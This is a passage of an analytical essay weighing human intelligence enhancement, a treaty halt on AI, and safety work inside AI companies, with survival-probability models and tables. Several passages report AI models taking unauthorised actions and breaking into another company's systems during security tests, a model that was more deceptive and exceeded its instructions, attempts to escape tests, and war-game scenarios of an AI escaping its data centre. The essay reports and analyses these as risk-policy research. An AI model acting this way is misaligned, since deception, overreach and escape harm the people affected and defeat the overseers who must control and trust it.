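A method of enhancing adults that took ten years to develop would be more than three times as likely to be ready in time as a genetic method that took twenty-five. This advantage shrinks if most of the danger comes in the next few years, as the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 believe, because a world that survives the first five years might then be nearly as likely to last twenty-five years as ten.

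Even 9.5% is optimistic, for two reasons. First, if half of all deals fail within ten years, and the rest keep failing at the rate that the AI Futures Project's estimates imply for years five to ten, only about a quarter last twenty-five years. Using 25% instead of 50% lowers the share of cases in which enhancement has enough time to 7%. Second, the first enhanced adults would still need time to do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to need many colleagues and years or decades of work, so the halt may need to last closer to forty years. A halt of only 10 or 20 years, as Bourgon expects, would end before the first children chosen by a new method had finished their training.

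### What a halt and enhancement do for each other

Suppose that enhanced researchers who arrived in time would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. On the starting assumptions, a programme to produce them would add 10 points with a halt and one point without one, so a halt would make the programme ten times as valuable.

Enhancement adds much less to the value of a halt. The pessimist in the earlier table put the chance of survival at 60% with a halt and 5% without. The enhancement programme would raise those figures to 70% and 6%, so each extra percentage point on the chance of a halt would add 0.64 points to the chance of survival instead of 0.55, about a sixth more. The two efforts complement each other, but enhancement work depends on the halt campaign far more than the reverse.

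Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that enhancement can't run alongside AI development and that the AI companies have to shut down first, because even people much smarter than Einstein could not solve alignment quickly in the middle of a race. Benson-Tilsen also ranks a pause first in *New cause area*, an essay from March 2026, but argues that humanity will still need a lasting way out of the danger. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which is pointless in the end unless somebody also patches the hull.

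He says that if enhancement is the only fix, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. That follows, but an extra year of pause would also help people working on alignment, treaties or safer kinds of AI, so it is worth more if any of those might succeed.

If a managed slowdown allowed AI researchers to solve alignment in the 2030s, children born through an enhancement programme that began today would grow up too late to be needed. Enhancement therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks that AI systems and today's humans will probably both fail to solve alignment, and that a halt to AI development could last a generation.

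### "AI is coming too soon"

Benson-Tilsen reports that funders have told him several times that they won't support genetic enhancement because advanced AI will arrive before it can matter. He agrees that enhancement would be almost useless if advanced AI arrives within 15 years. A reader of *New cause area* made the same objection, estimating that an enhanced newborn would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

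He complains that funders treat "soon" as certain. A project that takes 20 years has a 10% chance of being in time if the chance of such AI within 20 years is 90%, and a 60% chance if it is 40%. A funder who doesn't estimate the chance of such AI can't know whether to reject the project.

In his *FAQ* he also estimates how much finishing sooner would help. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds AI able to take over the world, the chance that nobody has built it is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50. A programme that saved the world in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore raise the chance of survival by about five percentage points. With a 10% yearly chance, it would raise it by about one.

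The arithmetic is right, but it depends on enhanced people being certain to ensure survival. If they add only 20 points to the chance of survival, the five-point gain falls to one point and the one-point gain falls to 0.2. Even that would require speeding up a whole field of biology by ten years. The pessimist's campaign team added 0.55 points in one year, so enhancement is the better route only if the ten-year acceleration takes fairly few resources.

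Benson-Tilsen thinks human intelligence enhancement may be worth working on because so few people have tried it. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on enhancement. The third person in a field can often do work that nobody else is doing, such as finding the laboratories that need money. But if the programme needs several hundred million dollars, a few early workers will achieve little unless others join them.

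He also disputes the forecasts of short timelines. He argues that AI models got most of their abilities by imitating human writing, still learn much less efficiently than people, and are worse at forming new concepts. He expects AI to speed up coding more than the research that matters most. As of late 2026, this is the weakest part of his reply. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress appeared three months later. It concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't prove that AI can supply every missing idea, but a funder can no longer assume that AI will help only slightly with research.

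### Smarter people could build AI faster

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments against his own position, not all of which he believes. The most serious is that research into new kinds of AI depends on difficult ideas, and more geniuses would produce more such ideas. Enhanced theorists could shorten a halt by discovering how to train dangerous AI on hardware that the treaty permits. Governments can find a large data centre by its electricity use and its chips, but they can't easily find a theorist with an ordinary computer.

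Alignment might gain less from the same people than AI development would. An AI developer can run an experiment and soon see whether a new method works, and thousands of developers can try different methods at once. But many alignment problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to build, and researchers often have to understand one constraint before they can look for the next. Benson-Tilsen grants that speeding up both fields equally wouldn't help either, because if AI development is ahead of alignment, the disaster would only come sooner.

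One critic argues that a world with more geniuses would probably develop dangerous AI sooner, because existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that alignment requires more intelligence than AI development does. He argues that people a little above average already contribute to AI development, while even very intelligent people have made almost no progress on alignment. If he is right, very large gains in intelligence would help alignment most, and small ones would mainly help AI companies.

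If he is right, the embryo selection on sale today may be the wrong method. Choosing among ten embryos adds a few IQ points, which increases the number of able engineers but produces hardly anyone of the calibre he wants. Repeated selection might produce both groups. A pessimist who accepts the threshold argument has a reason to support only the strong methods and to be uneasy about the weaker ones that will arrive first.

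He also hopes that smarter developers would recognise the danger and stop, or that a generation of brilliant critics would make the work embarrassing. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the people who run AI companies are very intelligent and many have heard the warnings, but they continue. Benson-Tilsen says that if exceptionally bright children were growing up much more enthusiastic about building AI, he would be considerably less keen on genetic enhancement and would put more effort into changing the culture around them.

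A halt reduces the risk that enhancement will speed up AI development, because it closes the best-paid jobs in the field to enhanced adults. Without a halt, companies would recruit them, and a government that feared a rival's enhancement programme might race to build superintelligence before the enhanced children grew up.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen describes the worry that enhancement would raise the abilities IQ tests measure without making people wiser about using them. The comparison is to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would be a menace unless an adult's self-control came with it, in which case the child would do little harm.

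One of Benson-Tilsen's readers concluded that good strategic judgement depends surprisingly little on intelligence, because millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI, even now that nearly everyone has heard of it. Benson-Tilsen called this probably his most important point of uncertainty.

Some of those millions have surely considered the danger and disagree about it, and many have good reasons to work on something else. But the observation undermines the idea that intelligence alone leads people to share MIRI's fears, and an enhanced generation might look at the same evidence and decide to build superintelligence.

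Benson-Tilsen's answer is to enhance a great many people. If, for illustration, one in a hundred had the patience, humility and judgement that alignment needs, 10,000 enhanced adults would include 100 such people. But some of the other 9,900 would go into AI development. Parents can't select for wisdom directly, because nobody has a good test of it and the genetics of personality are harder to work out than those of intelligence. Even if they could, they might prefer ambitious children.

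Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more selective approach, in which a team of visibly altruistic people slowly becomes more intelligent within a well-designed institution. That would make the 9,900 less of a problem, but it would bring back the risk that the team responsible for superintelligence tries to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that guarding against this might not be easy. Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because he thinks restricting it would be unjust and probably unworkable. A programme can't easily choose its team carefully and also give everyone access. If it uses genetic methods, it can't choose the team at birth, because nobody knows what a baby will want to do at twenty-five.

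### Changing children who cannot consent

Unlike an adult who volunteers for a brain implant, a child born from an engineered genome has not agreed to the changes, and neither have the descendants who may inherit them. Parents already make major decisions for their children, including whom to have them with, so lack of consent can't rule out every intervention. But it does require a high standard of safety for a technique whose main unsolved step could cause developmental disorders.

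Benson-Tilsen replies that the same technology could give children a better chance of long, healthy and mentally stable lives. He expects parents to want it, and regulators eventually to permit it, partly for this reason. A health benefit would be a good reason to use it on a particular child, but the need for alignment researchers is a much worse one because it makes the child a means of solving other people's problem. Dai suggested giving such children a broad education for whatever problems humanity might face. They would have to be free to ignore alignment, so a programme that respected this would produce fewer researchers than its planners hoped.

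Enhancement could also do social harm. If only rich families or countries could afford it, it would add to their advantages. Governments might coerce people into using it, or others might persecute the enhanced children. Equal access would reduce the inequality but not the coercion or persecution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such harms have to be weighed against extinction if no other solution looks as promising. The threat of extinction would justify accepting serious harms, but only in proportion to how much the programme reduced the probability of extinction, which on the figures above is about two percentage points.

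### Whether to offer enhancement to governments

Officials who hear the case for a halt will reasonably ask how it would end. If campaigners can answer only that researchers will keep thinking, they are asking for an indefinite ban. Enhancement gives campaigners a more definite plan, with stages that a government could fund and check.

Enhancement may also weaken the main argument for building superintelligence, that it would cure diseases and make everyone rich. Another page from If Anyone Builds It, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, makes this case to scientists and investors. If many more brilliant people were already making rapid progress in medicine, there would be less reason to risk building a dangerous machine. Benson-Tilsen expects the effect to be modest, since many developers want money or status and would find another justification. Critics add that companies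 expect AI to be cheaper than human geniuses and to arrive much sooner. An investor who hopes for a return by 2030 is unlikely to be swayed by the prospect of brilliant scientists in the 2050s.

Tying a halt on AI to human enhancement could do greater political damage. Benson-Tilsen himself calls genetic engineering the most contentious of the enhancement methods. Many people who might support a halt distrust attempts to remake nature, and some would oppose engineered children more strongly than they oppose AI. If opponents could describe the treaty as the first stage of a eugenics programme, campaigners would have to win the argument over enhancement as well as the one over AI. Countries that disagreed about enhancement might also find it harder to cooperate on AI.

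A treaty to halt AI doesn't need to take a position on enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares say they will work with anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, including people who would make enhancement illegal, and that the argument about enhancement can wait until the immediate danger is over. Leaving the question out of a treaty is sensible, but the research can't wait that long, because each year of delay in starting it is another year that the halt has to last. People who believe in enhancement therefore have reason to fund the unsolved laboratory steps now, separately from the campaign for a halt, and to justify that research by its medical benefits where those are real.

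Campaigners would still have to answer honestly when an official asked what they expected the halt to achieve. Those counting on enhanced researchers should say that the halt may have to last forty years, even though an official willing to accept ten years might then refuse.

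## The case for working inside AI companies

Enhanced researchers would need decades, and only governments could halt AI for that long. If no halt comes, a handful of companies will build the first superintelligence, and the people best placed to make it safer will be their employees. Working inside these companies is the only one of the three routes that doesn't depend on a treaty. In the survival model, it mainly raises *n*, the chance of survival without a halt.

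Safety staff can study a model before the public sees it, run experiments on the company's computers and argue against a release while there is still time to stop it. This work is worth a career only if humanity can survive without a halt, and if employees influence the company more than working there changes them.

### Survival by luck and modest effort

Holden Karnofsky defended the first of those conditions in *Success without dignity* (2023), his reply to Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising new ideas. He thought danger was likely by default but that people might get lucky twice.

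First, they would be lucky if AI systems of roughly human ability turned out to be fairly easy to align. Companies begin by training a model to imitate human writing, which gives it many human concepts, including the idea of doing what a supervisor wants. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If the rewards are accurate and this stage is short, the model might learn to be helpful rather than to fool the supervisor. Companies could improve the odds with precautions that take little effort, such as training other AIs to point out signs of danger.

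The second piece of luck would be having time to use these systems before anyone built much stronger ones. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that even a few months could yield millions of person-years of work. The AIs might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to act. They might also fix enough security holes for companies to contain stronger systems.

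Karnofsky discussed three main ways this could go wrong. AI might pass human level too quickly for anyone to use it at that level, human-level ability might itself bring dangerous ambitions, or a few hostile AIs might defeat many friendly ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but the combined risk could still be high. If each were 40% likely, all three were independent and any one would be fatal, humanity would have about a 22% chance of surviving. That is still more than four times the 5% that the pessimist in the earlier table gives.

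Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to both sides. Karnofsky had counted it as good news that the models of 2023 had received very little reinforcement learning, and correctly guessed that this would get worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that after models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests, both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning as a source of the problem. However, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents and found that they were trying to get a high score and had no longer-term scheme. Such systems are closer to the imperfect but usable AIs of Karnofsky's story than to the ones MIRI fears, though this may not be true of stronger models.

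By July 2025 Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, but he still put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50%. That estimate matters to his choice of work because the same gain in log-odds adds far more percentage points to a probability near 50% than to one near 1%.

### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at the start of 2025. He advises it on preparing for advanced AI, and much of his work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions that stronger models require. He told 80,000 Hours that a frontier company can reduce risk in three ways that others cannot. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract staff by behaving responsibly, which forces competitors to do the same, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

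Critics reply that the company is still racing. They often see AI as a coordination problem: everybody would like to slow down but fears being overtaken, and anyone who joins the race makes it worse. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks many of the racers don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. He expected that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, and less careful people would take over the money and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thought the trade-off was bad.

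Karnofsky's description of the racers looks less secure than it did in 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Endorsing a letter commits a company to little, and Karnofsky's main examples of people who would never want to slow down were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China. But at least two leading companies now say they are in the kind of coordination problem he rejected, so if worried staff withdrew, AI development might slow more than he supposed.

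Karnofsky is also far from neutral. His wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives the couple a large financial stake in the company. He acknowledges this and adds that nobody would have seen him as independent at a nonprofit either, so he gave up less by joining Anthropic than most people would. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work there.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had less to gain and was more pessimistic when he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic might well be the company that causes it. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in a hurry. He also thinks a wiser world would forbid Anthropic and its competitors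 to try.

He joined anyway, to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledges the obvious objection that an instruction not to take over the world is easy to write, and that the hard part is building an AI that obeys it. He answers that many kinds of behavior fall between obeying and flagrantly disobeying, and that what the document says about them could matter. The document may also determine whether an AI would help someone trying to seize power.

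Carlsmith believes the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision to work there depends on this, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. That argument holds as long as the person counts everything they contribute to the harm, such as lending the company a good name.

### Four ways to help from inside

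Technical research is the most common reason to join. Some of it needs the company's own training process, such as finding and removing cases where training accidentally rewarded a model for lying or cheating. The value of the research depends heavily on whether other companies copy the result. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of building an AI that takes over. Humanity then has a 33% chance of survival. Halving the risk at one company raises that to 37%, while halving it at all five raises it to 59%. This is why Karnofsky cares so much about making safety measures cheap.

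An insider can also gather evidence that persuades governments. Karnofsky doesn't see how the risk could become low without rules that bind every company, and Carlsmith notes that it would help to win such rules if the people who build the systems published credible evidence of danger. This work raises both *n* and *p*, the chance of a halt. But the employer decides what to publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence about the pace of research.

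Safety staff may also influence which models a company trains and releases. This is the most direct power an insider can have, and the easiest to check against what the company does.

Finally, an employee can tell the public what the company would rather keep quiet, usually by resigning. The public listens more to a former insider than to a stranger, but a person can resign only once at each company, and leaving ends their other kinds of influence there. Carlsmith tried to keep some freedom to speak without leaving. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there, but he may publish his other views as long as he makes clear that they are his alone. If he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

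### What the company gets in return

A company also gains from its safety staff. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably make it easier to sell, and Karnofsky acknowledges the argument that the most widely adopted safety techniques were really commercial improvements. He accepts that some people build more capable models because they are worried about safety, and that AI progress would slow if they stopped. A pessimist in one of those jobs has a much weaker case for working there than a colleague who studies how models deceive people.

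Respectable employees make a company look trustworthy. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that nobody would mistake his arrival for an endorsement, but most recruits don't write publicly about the danger their employer poses. Their presence hurts the campaign for a halt, since officials may find it harder to believe that a company is reckless when well-known critics work there. The harm is greater if the company hires so many of these people that too few are left to work in government or to criticise it, and Carlsmith concedes that he is adding to this problem by working at Anthropic.

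When safety and business conflict, the staff can advise but rarely decide. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him whether investors would simply replace Amodei if he tried to withdraw. The reader believed that, as of November 2024, a trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors couldn't replace him alone, although a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to amend the trust first.

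The last worry is that insiders come to think like their employer. Carlsmith expects some of this, and has tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his Anthropic shares fall in value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all when his job might require him to judge that further training was unsafe. Being able to afford a loss makes it easier to give unwelcome advice, but refusing the shares would remove the financial conflict of interest altogether.

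However, employees don't seem to talk themselves out of being afraid. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are more concerned. Their sense of what anyone can do may change instead. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic that month, described an atmosphere close to resignation, in which people accept that the race will happen and concentrate on doing their own part safely.

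### The resignations of 2026

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they expected every competitor to behave worse. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

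Two of his former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

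Neither man resigned. Nolan quotes Hubinger on the danger and not on his own career, but Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Together, those beliefs can justify staying. If the danger lies mainly in later models, researchers still have time to change how the company builds them, and a chance of extinction above 10% makes that work more urgent. But the same estimate would give someone a reason to leave if they thought their work was bringing those models closer without making them safer.

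According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges the risks and admits that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI. Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability needn't conflict, because stronger models usually follow their users' intentions more reliably. The executives accept that the exceptions can do more harm.

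By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well. According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. It had cancelled a model a few days earlier. That one decision supports the reply, but it is weak evidence of whether staff can raise concerns day to day, which is usually the issue when someone criticises a company's culture.

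People who leave an AI company can join an outside evaluator instead of campaigning, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because none can risk falling behind. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck. Evaluators such as METR get some of an insider's access without owning company shares or having sales targets to meet, but the companies decide how much access to give.

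In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asks safety-minded staff to leave. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with releasing the next model. He writes as someone who once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others of doing the same.

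Bengio also offers people who leave a place to do technical work. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. But it is unclear how LawZero's methods would reach the companies these people had left, which would still have the most powerful models and fewer people inside to argue for safer methods. Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time to force the companies to adopt them.

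His appeal is stronger if many people act on it together. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. If half of the 1,300 people who signed the July letter were researchers and all of those left, the companies would lose about 13% of their research staff in a few weeks and find it much harder to claim that they are responsible. If only one employee resigns, the company will probably hire somebody less worried as a replacement. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so an employee can't assume that the others will follow.

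### What insiders have changed so far

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that month that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic had held back a real advantage for about two months. But the main danger was misuse by hackers, which also worries a company's customers and its government, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back a profitable model over a danger that only its alignment researchers could see.

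The training pauses later that year did concern the models' behaviour. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic had previously said that it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails worked as intended (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

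Some in the industry credited the July letter with these pauses. The letter may have helped, but it was a response to the incidents, so it is hard to separate the staff's influence from the effect of the embarrassment the incidents caused. The pauses were also short. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. It paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing further incidents, according to the Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Each of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, but with superintelligence a company may have to stop on a warning alone.

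The changes made during the pauses may matter more than the lost weeks. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and stops the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it had been moving about 150 product engineers into security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan this was a good first step, but the industry needs a pace outsiders can predict and verify.

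GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a safety team's findings stopping a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

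This time the decision came before the model reached the public, and it depended on tests that safety staff run. But it also followed a summer of bad publicity, when releasing a deceptive model would have been unusually damaging, so the same findings might have had less influence a year earlier. Cancelling a release also doesn't address the danger inside the company, since the summer's worst incidents involved models under test. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide, and the same people could decide differently next time.

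Written policies have proved less dependable. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Karnofsky, whose job included planning the next version of the policy, had told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that companies were unwise to make ironclad promises and that people who relied on them would be disappointed. He recommends judging a company by its many decisions. An insider may sincerely believe that a flexible policy is safer, but it leaves outsiders without a clear rule to hold the company to, which weakens the position of any employee who wants to insist on stopping.

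A mid-2026 forum discussion about a pause at Anthropic concerns a short story, so it doesn't belong to this record. In the story, the company stops on its own and several governments quickly support it. One commenter doubted this and expected the real Anthropic to spend weeks trying every cheaper fix first, while losing perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. The commenter read Anthropic's current policy as requiring a company with a two-month lead to delay only until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained or had used up its lead. If that reading is right, the policy requires the least delay when competitors are closest.

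### How much an insider has to add

Whether to stay depends on what else the person would do. Lab work is a better choice than a year of campaigning for a halt if (1 − *p*) × Δ*n* is larger than what the campaign would add, plus any damage the lab work does to the chance of a halt. The table gives the smallest Δ*n* that would justify choosing lab work when *p* is 5%. The figures are illustrative, and the middle row describes someone who, like Karnofsky, starts near even odds.

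| | Campaign would add 0.1 points to *p* | Campaign would add 1 point | Campaign would add 1 point, and lab work lowers *p* by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (*n* = 5%, *h* = 60%) | 0.06 points | 0.58 points | 0.69 points |
| Even odds (*n* = 50%, *h* = 80%) | 0.03 points | 0.32 points | 0.38 points |
| Optimist (*n* = 70%, *h* = 85%) | 0.02 points | 0.16 points | 0.19 points |

These are net gains, so an employee has to subtract any harm they do by making AI arrive sooner. They should also count only what they achieve beyond what their replacement would have. Divided among the 10,000 campaigners described earlier, who each add one chance in a million to *p*, the pessimist's 0.58 points comes to about 0.6 in a million per person.

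The pessimist needs a larger increase in the chance of survival and also finds it harder to achieve. Raising survival from 5% to 5.58% means moving the log-odds about nine times as far as raising it from 50% to 50.32%. Preventing one disaster also achieves less for someone who expects another soon afterwards. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safety team makes its cancellation 20 percentage points more likely. The team prevents that catastrophe in 0.2% of cases, but humanity still has to survive everything that comes later. The chance of survival therefore rises by about 0.14 percentage points for the optimist, 0.1 for someone who starts at even odds and only 0.01 for the pessimist.

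On these figures, a pessimist can't justify staying by helping to block one bad release, unless the campaign would achieve almost nothing. They would need to work on something that also protects people from later models and spreads to other companies, or on evidence that makes a halt more likely. If they could leave as publicly as Coxon did, and that made a year of campaigning twice as effective, they would need to add more to *n* by staying, about 1.2 points. But the tenth resignation will attract less notice than the first, and an employee unknown outside the company may need to add closer to 0.06 points.

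## How likely a halt is, and what a partial one is worth

Anyone comparing the routes, including an employee thinking of leaving an AI company to campaign, needs some idea of how likely a halt is. People who call a halt hopeless often reason by listing everything that has to go right, giving each item a probability and multiplying them.

### Six steps in a row

A halt would save humanity only if American leaders wanted one, China agreed, the deal came in time, inspectors detected cheating, the deal lasted long enough and people used the extra time well. Each chance in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The figures are illustrative.

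| Step | Low case | Every step 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders want a halt | 30% | 45% |
| China agrees | 50% | 65% |
| The deal comes in time | 50% | 65% |
| Inspectors detect cheating | 70% | 85% |
| The deal lasts long enough | 50% | 65% |
| People use the time well | 60% | 75% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **7.9%** |

Two people may differ by only fifteen percentage points on whether China would sign a treaty. But if one of them is that much more optimistic about each of six steps, that person's estimate of the chance of a halt can be five times the other's. They can therefore hold similar views about every step and still disagree about whether a halt is worth devoting a career to.

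In the low case, the chance of getting a deal in time (the first three steps) is 7.5%, and the chance that such a deal then works (the last three) is 21%. Adding ten percentage points to the first step would raise the total from 1.6% to 2.1%, while adding them to detection would raise it only to 1.8%, because the same increase helps most on the least likely step. Improving detection may still be the better project if those ten points are much easier to gain.

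### Where the multiplication goes wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, close to the low case above, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives none of them a very high chance, and multiplies the chances to get a tiny probability, almost regardless of what the event is. People who do this tend to forget that success at one stage makes the next more likely, and they overlook other ways for the event to happen.

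The first mistake can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to become alarmed about AI or to stay calm. Each of the six steps is 25 percentage points more likely than in the low case if the world is alarmed, and 25 points less likely if it is calm. The average chance of each step is unchanged, but all six succeed 18.7% of the time in the alarmed world and almost never in the calm one, so the overall chance is 9.4% instead of 1.6%. If American leaders want a halt, the world is probably the alarmed one, and China's chance of agreeing is then 71%, not 50%. Anyone filling in the table has to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already succeeded, which is hard to imagine when they haven't.

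Alarm doesn't help with every step, however. The event that causes the alarm, and so makes the first two steps likely, may also make the third unlikely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in three or four of his group's roughly 100 war games, an AI escaped from its data centre and frightened governments agreed to shut most data centres down, but at least one government secretly carried on with a small number of smuggled chips. The escaped AI meanwhile moved between sets of laptops to avoid the police. The players ran out of time before a winner emerged. In other games, too, leaders tended to reverse course after an incident of this sort, usually too late.

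The table also describes only one path to a halt. The United States might regulate its own companies and persuade other countries to do the same, or a coalition might force a halt on a country that refused to sign. If three paths each had a 1.6% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 4.7%, but they aren't independent, since nearly all of them depend on worried leaders in Washington.

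One weakness in Yudkowsky's warning is that people remember Silver's forecast because it failed, while most candidates with a 2% chance do lose. The list above also omits some steps, such as the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal American treaty needs and the next president's opinion of the treaty. With inputs like these, the method supports a figure between 1% and 10% but can't narrow the range much further.

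### The published estimates

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a supplement by Eli Lifland in which five Plan A authors estimated how likely each of their plans was to happen. Kokotajlo has since changed his own figures. When he spoke to Lawfare on 3 August 2026, the host read out his estimates from before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute them.

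| What the estimate covers | Estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% | The authors, July 2026, in 80,000 Hours |
| Plan A happens | 3–15% | Five authors, in Hamamoto |
| Plan A happens, before and after the break-in | 15%, then 18% | Kokotajlo, in Lawfare |
| Domestic rules slow American companies by at least two months, without sabotage of China | 8–25% | Five authors, in Hamamoto |
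| Companies race at nearly full speed (Plan D) | 25–50% | Five authors, in Hamamoto |
| Plan D happens, before and after the break-in | 30%, then 20% | Kokotajlo, in Lawfare |
| Total catastrophe, if Plan A happens | About 15% | Kokotajlo, July 2026, in 80,000 Hours |
| Humanity avoids an AI takeover, if Plan A happens | 70–81% | Five authors, in Hamamoto |

Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, gave the 50% estimate for Plan D, so he thought governments were as likely as not to do almost nothing. After the break-in, Kokotajlo lowered his probability for Plan D by ten percentage points but raised Plan A's by only three. The other seven must have gone to something in between or to a shutdown. He seems to have become more hopeful about government action in general, but only slightly more hopeful about a deal with China.

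None of these numbers is an estimate for a full halt. The supplement counts Plan S, the group's shutdown plan, under "Other". Larsen thinks a shutdown would probably be slightly harder than Plan A, which suggests a figure at or below those in the table. MIRI offers only Duleba's phrase about an incredible longshot.

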